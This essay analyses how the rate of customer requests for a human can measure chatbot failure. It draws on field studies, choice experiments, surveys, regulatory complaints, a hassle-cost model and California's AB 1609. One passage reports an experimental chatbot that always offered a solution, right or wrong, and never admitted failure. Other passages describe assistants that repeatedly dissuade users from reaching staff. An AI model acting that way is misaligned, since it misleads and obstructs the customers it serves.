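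At Alibaba, the software flagged frustration late in the chat, when customers were already angry. Workers handled an average of 43% of the exchanges in those chats, compared with 65% when the software flagged a problem the assistant couldn't handle. Very roughly, the assistant had seven exchanges with a frustrated customer before a worker took over, and three with the other customers.

The workers then did less for the frustrated customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in chats where the problem was beyond the assistant's abilities, and they took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 57.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers gave up on customers who seemed impossible to win back. Another possible explanation is that the assistant had already tried most of the useful steps.

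When workers stepped in on their own judgement, they did so earlier, and re-contact was, if anything, lower than in human-handled chats. This suggests that early help works better but doesn't prove it, because the workers may have chosen chats they thought they could resolve.

The request rate can also lag behind changes in a service. At the software company, customers' messages became more positive as soon as workers had the AI tool, but requests for a manager declined gradually. Workers learning from the tool may explain part of the delay. Still, a shop that checks the request rate a few days after changing its assistant might wrongly conclude that nothing has improved.

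The AT&T researchers did not want to wait for the caller, so they trained a program to predict from the start of a call whether it would go wrong. The program used measurements such as how long the caller spoke and the system's confidence score for its interpretation.

| | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problem calls flagged | 31.6% | 49.5% |
| Share of flags that were right | 56.6% | 79.7% |

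The program did much better when it waited for the second exchange, but 23% of calls had only two exchanges, so the warning came too late to help those callers.

The program was also worst at finding the failures that people had missed, which were the calls in which the system completed the wrong task. After two exchanges it flagged only 31% of these, compared with 64% of the calls that ended in a hang-up and 59% of the takeovers. Walker and colleagues then trained a version on equal numbers of successful calls and wrong-task calls. It caught 79% of the wrong-task calls but also flagged 39% of the successful ones. Successful calls were more than five times as common as wrong-task calls in real traffic, so at those rates only about 27% of its flags would have been right, leaving aside hang-ups and takeovers.

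Whether to act on such a warning depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Walker and colleagues distinguish the cost of a needless transfer, which uses staff time, from the cost of a failure, which may lose a customer. Transferring is worthwhile when:

*p × cost of a failure > (1 − p) × cost of a needless transfer*

If a failure and a needless transfer are equally bad, as the researchers assumed, transferring the user to a human makes sense whenever the assistant's chance of failing is above 50%. By that standard, even the warning after one exchange was worth acting on. If a failure is four times as bad as a needless transfer, the threshold drops to 20%.

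The same rule applies to requests for a human. At the shop, 70% of these requests indicate a failure, so the shop is worse off granting them immediately only if a needless transfer costs it more than 2.3 times as much as a failure.

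## How to separate failure from a preference for people

In the shop's log, 450 of the 1,500 requests for a human came without a failure, mostly because the user had not yet described a problem. The assistant might have solved many of those problems if the users had let it try. Before the shop discounts these requests, it needs to know why people turn down an assistant that could have helped them.

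Suppose a customer cares only about her time. A person would take her 4 minutes to reach and 4 more to solve her problem. The assistant answers at once, takes 2 minutes and solves half of all cases. If it fails, she waits 3 minutes for a person, who then needs the same 4 minutes. Her expected times are:

*person: 4 + 4 = 8 minutes*

*assistant: 2 + ½ × (3 + 4) = 5.5 minutes*

The two options break even when the assistant's success rate *p* satisfies:

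*2 + (1 − p) × 7 = 8, so p = 1/7*

With these waiting times, any assistant that solves more than one case in seven saves her time on average. Real assistants seem to do better. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent customer-service episode. Chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of the problems people took to them. At 34%, her expected time would be 6.6 minutes. But human staff had solved 79% to 87%, and people rated them 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the chatbots.

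### Three aversions

Kagan and colleagues then ran online experiments to see whether people choose the faster option. In the main experiment, they analysed the choices of 597 Americans, who each chose 33 times between two ways of completing a simulated service request. One option was a queue followed by a service that always worked. The other was a service that started immediately but could fail, in which case the person had to queue for a second service. The researchers varied the chance of success from 25% to 75%, the length of the first service and the wait after a failure.

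Participants received a fixed payment whatever they chose, but first they had to sit through three of their choices, picked at random. Slow choices therefore made them wait longer, though the total wait averaged only 40 seconds in a short version of the experiment and 80 seconds in a long one.

The design separates three reasons for avoiding the option that might fail. Transfer aversion is a dislike of going through several stages. Risk aversion, in this setting, is a dislike of not knowing how long the service will take. Algorithm aversion is a dislike of dealing with a machine. Each participant saw one of three treatments:

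| Treatment | What participants saw | Aversions that could affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No context, deterministic | Two unlabelled options; the second one always had two stages | Transfer |
| No context | Two unlabelled options; the second one might end after one stage | Transfer and risk |
| Context | The same choice, labelled "live agent" and "chatbot" | Transfer, risk and algorithm |

The expected times were the same in all three treatments, so the difference in choices between one treatment and the next isolates one aversion. Participants made choices in sets of 11. The queue for the live agent was faster on average in the first five, the two options were tied in the sixth, and the two-stage option was faster in the last five. Someone who cared only about time would pick the two-stage option 5.5 times out of 11 on average.

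Participants in the first treatment picked it 4.47 times in the short version and 4.32 times in the long one. They avoided it about a fifth more often than time alone would justify, although nobody had mentioned a machine and nothing was uncertain. Adding uncertainty reduced its use further. Adding the labels made no significant difference in the short version, and the effect in the long one was barely significant on a one-sided test.

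Across the treatments, when the two-stage option was faster, people chose it 10 to 70 percentage points less often than they would have if they were minimising expected time. The labels accounted for at most about 10 points of this gap. Kagan and colleagues call the combination of transfer aversion and risk aversion "gatekeeper aversion", because the first stage stands between the customer and someone who can certainly help. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also identifies gatekeeper aversion as a key reason people underuse chatbots, with algorithm aversion adding to it.

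Two smaller tests support the view that people object to the process more than to the machine. In the first, 113 people tried a chatbot and a live agent for 20 seconds each, then chose one for another 40 seconds. Of these, 56 (49.56%) chose the live agent. In the second, 100 people chose between two processes that differed only in the label on the first stage, which had an even chance of failing in both. Of these, 49 chose the human.

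With so few participants, either test could have missed a bias of almost 9 points towards people. The "live agent" was also only a label and some on-screen prompts. In a later experiment, research assistants played the live agent in a real chat, and use of the chatbot fell by 7 points. People may therefore have a modest preference for other people, but it is much too small to explain a gap of up to 70 points.

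Part of the gap may come from difficulty comparing the times rather than from aversion. When Kagan and colleagues displayed the average total time for each option, use of the chatbot in the long version rose by up to 20 points, presumably because some participants had not worked out which option was faster. A customer choosing between 8 minutes and a gamble on 2 or 9 would have the same difficulty, and shops don't give customers all the figures.

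A customer who understands the figures might still have good reason to choose a person. Suppose that starting again after a failure feels as bad to her as *c* extra minutes of waiting. She will choose a person if:

*5.5 + ½ × c > 8, so c > 5*

Five minutes doesn't seem excessive if a user has to type out the whole story twice. Passing the assistant's conversation to the staff would reduce *c*, and might reduce requests for a human without any change in the assistant's answers. So when a coder records that a user "prefers a person", the user may have been avoiding a bad handover.

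Whether a chatbot admits failure also affects how much people use it. In one treatment, the chatbot always offered a solution, right or wrong, instead of admitting when it had none. In the short version, people used it 5 to 10 points less in the choices where it was faster. The long version showed no such effect, so this finding is less certain than the one about transfers.

People may also object to a company's reasons for using an assistant. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and colleagues (2023), in which customers disliked service bots because they thought the company was using them to save money at customers' expense. Customers could still object for this reason however much faster the bots became.

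### When most people choose the AI

If people avoid assistants mainly because they expect a second stage, they should be more willing to use an AI that does the whole job. A field experiment on job interviews fits this prediction. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service workers in the Philippines. PSG randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision.

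Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. The share was 81.63% among the 9,659 who applied remotely and 69.30% among the 3,420 who walked into a recruitment office.

These choices don't show that most people prefer talking to a machine, because the AI was also more convenient. It could hold an interview at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. If remote applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. This gave the AI a chance to make a good impression that recruiters didn't have.

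Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists perceived fairness and a more standardised interview among the likely reasons applicants chose the AI interviewer. In a survey of applicants, 3.3% of those in the AI group felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Only 14% of recipients completed the survey, so these figures are rough. Even among respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% had chosen the AI interviewer.

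The human recruiter's role after the interview may also have reassured applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, cites two studies that found applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. When an AI assistant refuses a customer a refund, she often has no assurance that a human will review the decision, so she asks for a human.

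In the AI group, which had no choice of interviewer, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI. Since PSG formed the groups at random, about 22% of this group would presumably have chosen a human if they could. Most of those people must have completed the AI interview or dropped out without giving that reason. A shop that counts only explicit refusals will therefore miss many people who would have preferred a person, just as it misses many failures.

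The results for applicants were slightly better with the AI:

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted a higher offer rate with the AI. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, but he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

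About a fifth of applicants turned down the AI interviewer, even though it gave applicants a better chance of a job on average. PSG would have been wrong to treat their choice as evidence that the AI was failing the average applicant, but it might still have been failing those who chose a human. They scored higher on the company's language test (3.37 out of 6, compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI) and on its analytical test. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research that treats the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. Similarly, the customer with the 45-day-old shoes asks for a person because a person might bend the rule.

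### Testing whether the assistant would have helped

A shop could use the same three groups to find out how well its assistant would have served the people who avoid it. It would assign some customers to the assistant, some to a person, and let the rest choose. Suppose the assistant solves 60% of problems in the first group. In the group with a choice, 75% choose the assistant, and it solves 62% of their problems. The first group contains the same mix of people, so its 60% must be an average of those who would have chosen the assistant and those who would not:

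*0.60 = 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × q*

*q = (0.60 − 0.465) ÷ 0.25 = 0.54*

The assistant would have solved 54% of the problems of people who chose a human (*q*). That is slightly lower than its rate for everyone else, but most of these customers would not have needed a person. If *q* were 20%, they would be right to avoid the assistant, and the shop should treat their requests as a warning.

The calculation assumes that having a choice doesn't change how well the assistant does. It also needs a lot of customers, because dividing by 0.25 magnifies any sampling error. With 1,000 customers in each group, the 54% could be off by about 16 points either way, and with 10,000 by about 5. The human group isn't needed for this calculation, but it would show how much better a person would have done. To be fair to customers in the assistant group, the shop should still let them reach a person when they ask,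 and count a problem as solved by the assistant only if it was solved before that.

### What past assistants leave behind

Customers can't know an assistant's success rate before they try it, so they guess from the assistants they have used before. The customer in the first example might expect a success rate of only 10% because her last few chatbots were useless. Her expected time with the assistant would then be 8.3 minutes, and she would ask for a person even if she had no aversion of any kind. The shop's assistant might solve half of all cases, but she wouldn't find out because she wouldn't try it.

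A Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 individual and business customers, conducted in February and March 2026, suggests that such experiences matter. Gartner sells research and advice to companies, including those that run customer-service departments, so it benefits if they think they need guidance. Only 7% of respondents had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with a company's customer service, although 49% said they would have accepted one if offered. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

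The gap between 49% and 7% is not a pure measure of reluctance, because some companies had no chatbot to offer. Availability alone would explain the whole gap only if about one company in seven had one:

*7% ÷ 49% = 0.14*

The true share is probably higher, which would mean that many people who say they are willing to use a chatbot choose something else when they need help. The 27% also reflects only what people say they would do. If customers overstate their willingness to use chatbots, they may also overstate their determination never to use one again.

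The same survey gives some reason to think that the reluctance concerns companies' chatbots rather than AI in general. Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. An earlier Gartner survey of 497 customers (2023) put use of company chatbots at 8%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the companies, since people may ask ChatGPT how to word a complaint and still need the shop to issue the refund, but ChatGPT also doesn't keep them from reaching the shop's staff.

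Most customers want to be able to reach a person, even if they are happy to try the assistant first. In the 2026 survey, 50% said that AI made their dealings with companies easier, and 87% called the option of reaching a person essential. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use an assistant what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. Gatekeeper aversion would predict this, because customers lose less from a failed first stage when they can leave it easily. A shop that makes it easier to reach a person might therefore get more requests for a human and also more people willing to try its assistant first.

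### Separating first-message requests

The shop can't run an experiment every month, but it can make its ordinary figures less sensitive to customers' preference for people. The simplest step is to track the 300 first-message requests separately from the 1,200 later ones. The later requests occur in 12.4% of the other 9,700 conversations.

Later requests are much better evidence of failure. The 240 first-message requests that gave the coders nothing to go on don't count as failures, but some of the other 60 may have come with a problem that the assistant left unsolved. Depending on how many did, the share of later requests that mark a failure is between:

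*990 ÷ 1,200 = 82.5% and 1,050 ÷ 1,200 = 87.5%*

Of all 1,500 requests, 70% involved a failure. Counting only the later requests misses very few additional failures, since they still identify at least 990 of the shop's 2,970 (33%, compared with 35% for all requests).

One rate can change while the other stays the same, so the shop needs to watch both. Suppose a news story about bad chatbots doubles first-message requests to 600. If the extra 300 people are typical users, the overall request rate rises to 17.6%, while the later rate stays at 12.4%. The assistant is no worse, but only the later rate shows this. If the extra 300 are instead people who would otherwise have asked at turn three, the overall rate stays at 15% and the later rate falls to 900 ÷ 9,400, or 9.6%. A manager who looked only at the later rate would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved.

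The assistant has already failed some of the users who ask for a person in their first message. The shop can look up each user's previous conversation. If it ended with the problem unsolved, the new request is evidence of that failure, and the shop should not record it as a preference for people. It should also avoid counting the same failure twice.

### Comparing like with like

People ask for a human more often about some problems than others, and the mix of problems changes from month to month. Suppose that 5,700 of the 9,700 remaining conversations are about where an order is, and 8% of those users ask for a human. The other 4,000 are about refunds and damaged goods, and 18.6% ask:

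*0.08 × 5,700 + 0.186 × 4,000 = 456 + 744 = 1,200*

Next month the courier has a bad spell, and the two groups swap sizes. If the assistant performs exactly as before within each group, the rate still rises:

*(0.08 × 4,000 + 0.186 × 5,700) ÷ 9,700 = 14.2%*

To remove this effect, the shop can calculate the rate for each kind of problem and weight the results by the first month's mix, which brings the figure back to 12.4%. The categories should reflect the stakes as well as the subject. A customer may be happy to let an assistant look for a $10 phone case but want a person for a $2,000 laptop, even though the assistant would do the same thing in both cases. In Kagan and colleagues' first experiment, doubling all the waiting times reduced use of the two-stage option by an average of 4.4 points.

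Weighting can also hide a real failure. If the assistant starts misreading delivery questions as refund claims, and the shop relies on the assistant's labels, the mix of problems will appear to have changed. People or a separate model should label the problems from what the user wrote.

### Following new users

A shop's regular customers are a poor group for tracking changes in its assistant. Those who remember an older, worse version may keep asking for a human long after the shop has replaced it. Others will have given up on the chat and phoned instead. This leaves the customers who are happy with the assistant, so the rate of requests for a human can fall even if the assistant hasn't improved.

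This sort of selection may explain a result from Kagan and colleagues that seems to contradict Gartner's. Participants who had used chatbots before the experiment chose the chatbot option 13% to 26% more often than those who had not. Experience may have reassured them, but people who dislike chatbots are also less likely to have used one.

Comparing only new users avoids some of these problems. The shop can compare people who first talked to the assistant in a given month with those who first did so in earlier months. New users still bring expectations from other companies' chatbots, but those expectations probably change more slowly than the shop's own software.

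Tracking new users into their second conversation shows how the first one affected their willingness to use the assistant. Suppose 2% of those whose problem the assistant solved start their next conversation by asking for a human, compared with 12% of those whose problem it didn't solve. Some of the difference could arise because people who had difficult problems the first time have difficult problems again, so the shop should compare users with similar problems. If a large difference remains, many of the requests it gets in first messages are probably a response to its own assistant. The comparison leaves out users who never came back, who may have had the worst experiences.

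### Checking differences between groups

Discounting first-message requests is risky when some groups of users make them far more often than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 conversations are with customers over 70, and that 90 of those (9%) open with a request for a human, compared with 210 of the other 9,000 (2.3%). The higher rate doesn't by itself show that older people prefer talking to a person.

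Before the shop attributes older customers' requests for a person to preference, it should check how often the assistant solves the problems of those who try it. It could draw random samples of 200 conversations with older customers and 200 with everyone else, leaving out those where the customer asked for a person in the first message, and have people judge whether the assistant solved the problem. If it failed 100 of the older customers (50%) and 56 of the others (28%), the difference would be too large to be chance. Older customers would then have good reason to ask for a person, and by discounting their requests the shop would discard evidence of failure from the group the assistant fails more often.

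If the failure rates are similar, preference becomes a more likely explanation, but some customers may still have to work harder than others to get the same result. A customer with a hand tremor might get her refund from the assistant after 20 minutes of painful typing. Her conversation counts as a success, but next time she asks for a person immediately. Comparing how many turns and how much time conversations take would reveal some of this extra effort. With voice assistants, the shop should also check how often callers with a strong accent or a stammer have to repeat themselves.

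A low request rate in one group does not necessarily mean that the assistant fails that group less often, because its members may be less likely to ask for a human after a failure. Someone who is not confident in the shop's language may put up with a poor assistant rather than talk to a stranger on the phone. In the interview experiment, the applicants who chose the AI had lower English scores than those who chose a human. Their reasons may have been different, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who struggle with a language will always ask for a human. For such users, auditing the conversations they leave without making a request is more important than counting requests.

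Age and language are often in a customer's account, but disability usually isn't, and guessing it from how someone types would be unreliable and intrusive. The shop can invite customers to say whether they use a screen reader or need other adjustments, and explain why it is asking. It can also pay disabled people to bring their own problems to the assistant and report what happened. A few dozen testers are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they can discover, for example, that the button for reaching a person doesn't work with a screen reader, which counting clicks wouldn't reveal.

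## Whether users could find the human option

The shop may accidentally hide its button from people who use screen readers, or deliberately hide it from everyone. Fewer people ask for a human in both cases, and the request rate doesn't show why.

Suppose the shop removes the "talk to a person" button from its chat. Customers can still type a request for a person, but the shop doesn't tell them so. Over the next 10,000 conversations, half of the people who would have asked leave without asking, and the assistant solves none of their problems.

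| | Option visible | Option hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a human | 1,500 | 750 |
| Transfers after a request | 1,200 | 600 |
| Transfers without a request | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmed resolutions by the assistant | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Silent departures | 3,200 | 3,950 |
| Containment rate | 83% | 89% |

The containment rate rises by six points and 600 fewer customers reach staff, but the assistant solves no more problems than before. If staff solve 80% of the problems they take on, 480 fewer customers get a solution.

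This doesn't show up in the shop's other figures. The shop still grants 80% of requests (600 of 750). A manager who estimated the failure rate from the new request rate, assuming that users ask as readily as before, would think it had dropped from 30% to 4%, when it is still 30%.

An audit of the silent departures would detect the change. If 70% of the people who stopped asking had a problem the assistant failed to solve, the same share as for requests in general, the silent group now contains 1,280 + 525 = 1,805 failures. A random sample of 400 would give an interval of about 1,610 to 2,000, well above the earlier one of 1,130 to 1,430.

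### How operators make people hard to reach

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and debt collectors. Its June 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, quotes several complaints from people who could not get past an automated system.

One person received a notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The collector's phone menu kept asking for account information and its chat kept sending them to a login page, but they had no account. Another person found that every phone number led to an automated system and that the chatbot had a typing screen that didn't accept text. A credit card customer who tried to pay on the due date got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. A fourth person had spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a frozen credit report that was delaying a mortgage.

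Some systems hang up on callers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a statement by Rick Chavez Zbur, the California legislator behind a new law on customer service, that mentions disconnected calls among the problems he wanted to fix. Other systems wear people down with repeated offers and questions. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on dark patterns in financial services, cites a US Federal Trade Commission complaint about Amazon's multi-step process for cancelling a subscription, which the company allegedly called the "Iliad Flow" internally. An assistant that answers every request for a person with another suggestion wears users down in much the same way.

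These designs leave different traces in the operator's records, and some leave none:

| Design | What the operator is likely to record |
|---|---|
| No visible way to ask | A silent departure |
| No phone number on the website | Nothing, because nobody calls |
| A menu that demands an account number | An invalid entry, then a hang-up |
| Repeated attempts to dissuade | A request without a transfer, if the log keeps requests |
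| A long queue | An announced transfer, but no reply from staff |
| Disconnection | A call that ended in the menu, which counts as contained |

The complaints show that these things happen but not how often. The CFPB chose which ones to quote, gives no total, and leaves out the companies' side. Most of the quoted complaints also predate banks' use of large language models. A modern assistant would probably understand that someone has no account, but it can't transfer them to staff if the operator hasn't given it a way to.

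The CFPB also explains why competition may not fix this. Customers usually find out how bad a company's service is only after signing up, and nobody chooses their mortgage servicer or credit-reporting agency. A company in that position can save money by pushing people towards a chatbot without losing many customers.

### Why a company may profit from hassle

A company that makes staff hard to reach saves on wages and may also pay out less in refunds. Dukes and Zhu (2019) model this mathematically in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, using a customer-service department with two levels. First-level staff can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to go to a manager. Dukes and Zhu call the extra time and annoyance this involves her "hassle cost".

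A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the shop's assistant can refund up to $50, and staff will pay the full amount. Reaching staff costs each customer the equivalent of $30 in hassle. Of 100 customers with valid claims, half have lost $60 and half have lost $180:

*$60 − $50 = $10, which is less than $30, so she takes the $50*

*$180 − $50 = $130, which is more than $30, so he asks for a person*

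The shop pays 50 × $50 + 50 × $180 = $11,500, instead of the $12,000 it owes. It also saves the staff time that the other 50 claims would have taken.

The hassle also deters some dishonest customers. Suppose a man who has lost nothing claims $180 and gets $50 from the assistant. If staff would believe him one time in five, asking them for the other $130 is worth 0.2 × $130 = $26 to him. That is less than the $30 of hassle, so he doesn't ask. The shop can reasonably cite this benefit, but the same hassle stopped 50 honest customers from getting their last $10.

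The strategy is profitable only if staff are hard enough to reach. If reaching them cost customers just $5, all the honest ones would ask, and the shop would pay the full $12,000 plus the wages of the staff who handled the claims. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an earlier version of the work, found that a tiered system is profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. In that version, the company also gives first-level staff more authority when the product is more expensive.

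Customers must also be unlikely to leave. The shop loses its $500 saving if five of the 50 underpaid customers go elsewhere and each would have brought in $100 of future profit. Zhu says in a University of Minnesota article that companies that depend on long-term customers have fewer tiers and pay more compensation, but probably raise their prices to cover the cost. Companies with few competitors have less reason to worry about losing customers, according to Dukes and Zhu's article *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019).

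Dukes and Zhu's work shows that hassle can be profitable, but not how many companies create it for that reason. They interviewed call-centre managers and looked at customer service in over a dozen companies. At one call centre in India, which worked for a company that sold language courses, first-level staff could not give refunds and told callers who insisted to phone the US headquarters during business hours. Companies might also limit first-level refunds because new staff make mistakes. Zhu told the Star Tribune, in *'Your call is important to us'*, that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports, and had not measured customer service across industries.

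The model describes human staff, but an assistant fits the first-level role even better, because the operator can set its refund limit in one line of instructions and the assistant never exceeds that limit out of sympathy.

If the model is right, people with small losses are the first to stop asking. The remaining requests come from people with larger losses, so a larger share of those requests may reflect real failures. A manager who looked only at precision would think the signal had improved, when it was missing more failures than before. Dukes and Zhu also point to research suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs. These groups would then ask less often and receive less money for the same problem.

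### Testing the route to a person

Test callers can find out how hard it is to reach someone, whatever the operator's motive. Each caller gets a realistic problem and an ordinary customer account. Two kinds of caller are useful. People who have never used the shop's assistant can show whether the option is easy to find. Others should follow a script and ask for a person in fixed words at a fixed turn, so that the results are comparable from month to month. They should all record:

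- the seconds and steps it took to find a way to ask
- how many times the assistant refused or suggested something else before the transfer
- the seconds from the first request to the first reply from a person
- how the attempt ended, including any dropped connection

The shop's employees are poor testers of the first item because they know where the button is. The calls should also cover different hours, devices and languages, and some of the callers should use screen readers.

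A summary of the results can easily leave out the worst cases. Suppose 85 of 100 callers reach a person after an average of 9 minutes, and the other 15 give up after half an hour. Reporting an average wait of 9 minutes describes only the 85. A better summary is the share of all 100 callers who reached a person within 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Small tests can also miss rare problems. If none of 60 calls drops, the true rate of dropped calls could still be as high as 5%.

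An auditor also shouldn't add everything up into a single score. Suppose that placing an order on a website takes 4 steps and 6 pieces of information, and the website never asks the customer to reconsider. Reaching a person takes 7 steps and no information, but the assistant twice urges the customer to stay. The totals are 10 and 9, so reaching a person looks slightly easier. *Redesigning Trust* discusses the same problem with an invented example about cancelling an account. It proposes comparing each item separately and calling a design fair only if, on every item, leaving is no harder than joining. The website fails this test because reaching a person takes more steps than ordering and involves more attempts to dissuade the customer.

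That standard is a little too strict for customer service. A question such as "Is this about a delivery or a return?" adds a step, but it may also get the customer to someone who can help. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), an analysis of European law, distinguishes friction that merely annoys people from friction that effectively deters them from a choice. A shop can't tell the two apart by counting steps; it has to change the design and see whether people behave differently.

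### Randomising how visible the option is

*More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to this in the chat on a telecoms company's website. The assistant introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but employees behind the scenes answered any message that the software interpreted with low confidence. Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to different versions of the chat. In about half of the chats, the welcome message added that a human colleague would answer if Lisa could not. The researchers also varied whether Lisa told customers when a colleague was taking over.

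Only 3.3% of chats contained an explicit request for an employee, but customers who saw the added sentence in the welcome message were more likely to make one (p < 0.001). The researchers also rated how fully each chat had resolved the customer's problem and found no significant difference between the versions.

This doesn't quite prove that the assistant failed equally often in each version. Customers who knew about the human colleagues wrote longer messages, which were harder for the software to interpret, so some of the extra requests may have followed real trouble with the assistant. Employees sent an average of 1.03 replies per chat when only the welcome message mentioned them, compared with 0.74 when there was no disclosure. The ratings also cover the assistant and the employees together.

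Gnewuch and colleagues call the result on requests preliminary. They suggest that people may be less willing to deal with a chatbot when they know humans are available to help. Some customers may also not have realised that a human was available.

The shop could run a more direct trial. For one month, it randomly gives half of its customers a prominent button for reaching a person and leaves the option hidden for the rest. It assigns customers rather than conversations, because someone who has seen the button once may remember it. Suppose each group has 5,000 conversations:

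| | Hidden option | Prominent button |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a human | 375 (7.5%) | 750 (15%) |
| Transfers after a request | 300 | 600 |
| Problems solved by staff after a request | 240 | 480 |
| Confirmed resolutions by the assistant | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Showing the button raises the request rate by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6.3 to 8.7. Because the button was shown to customers at random, differences between the customers or their problems are very unlikely to explain a gap this large. At least half of the people who would ask for a human if they saw the button don't ask when it's hidden.

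The trial can also show whether the extra requests did any good. Staff solved 240 more problems in the group with the button, or 4.8% of its conversations:

*extra problems solved per extra request = 4.8 ÷ 7.5 = 0.64*

This calculation assumes that the button helps only by prompting requests. But customers who can see a way to reach a human may also be more patient with the assistant, which would increase the number of problems it resolves itself. That number would fall if people used the button for problems the assistant could have solved in a minute.

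The trial doesn't show why anyone asked for a human, or how often the assistant failed. Coders still have to read the requests in both groups. If 300 of the 375 requests in the first group followed a failure, and 525 of the 750 in the second, then 225 of the 375 extra requests (60%) followed a failure. The button would be prompting requests from many users the assistant had failed, along with some who just prefer a person.

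The trial also doesn't show the total number of people who want a human, because a larger button might bring in more requests. The shop could test one as a third version, and if requests don't rise, most people who want a human can probably already find the option. The shop should also expect longer waits if it gives everyone the button, because staff would then receive 1,500 requests, up from 1,125 during the trial, when both groups share one queue.

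### California's law and its counterparts

California will require large companies to meet some of the standards that test callers measure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It applies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

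The enacted text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. It excludes services that have a free version, hospitals, some regulated telephone and water services, and credit-reporting agencies, so it probably wouldn't help the person with the frozen credit report.

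During business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Companies may not present a chatbot as a human.

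Companies act in "good faith" if they use "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" meant to achieve compliance, so a company that misses the limit on a busy day hasn't necessarily broken the law. Only public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

The text doesn't specify whether every failed request is a separate violation. If the law covered the shop and each of its original 300 unmet requests were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 + 299 × $10,000 = $2,995,000. If they were all one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

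The law is weakest on whether customers can see the option. A June 2026 draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" feature. The enacted version requires only a simple one, which can be a commonly understood command or a spoken request. A chat with no button would seem to comply if typing "agent" worked. Scripted test callers would find nothing wrong with it, even though customers who didn't know the word couldn't reach a human.

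A bill in the New York State Senate would apply to smaller companies, those with at least 100 employees and more than $50 million in annual revenue. It would require them to offer a free telephone line on which customers can reach a human. California doesn't require companies without a phone line to add one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

The European Union gives consumers a right to human help in one industry, financial services sold at a distance. The right comes from Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, a consumer can obtain human intervention on request before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive sets no limit in minutes on the wait, so a bank could connect someone considering a loan faster than someone who already has one.

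Request rates are easier to compare when companies have to meet the same minimum standard. If two companies both connect people within 15 minutes, a low rate at one of them is less likely to be the result of a long queue, though the companies still differ in other ways. California complicates the comparison by allowing appointments. An operator that answers every request with a phone call the next day may comply with the law, but some customers will have given up by then. The operator should log appointments separately from immediate transfers and record whether each call took place.

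### What businesses object to

A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the June draft, arguing that the bill would be expensive to comply with, could make service worse and would raise prices. The telecoms experiment gives this some support. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosing human involvement raised the cost of that involvement by 38% to 70%, and customers' problems were no better resolved. But those customers already got a human answer whenever the assistant was unsure, so companies that leave people stuck in a loop with an assistant have much more room to improve.

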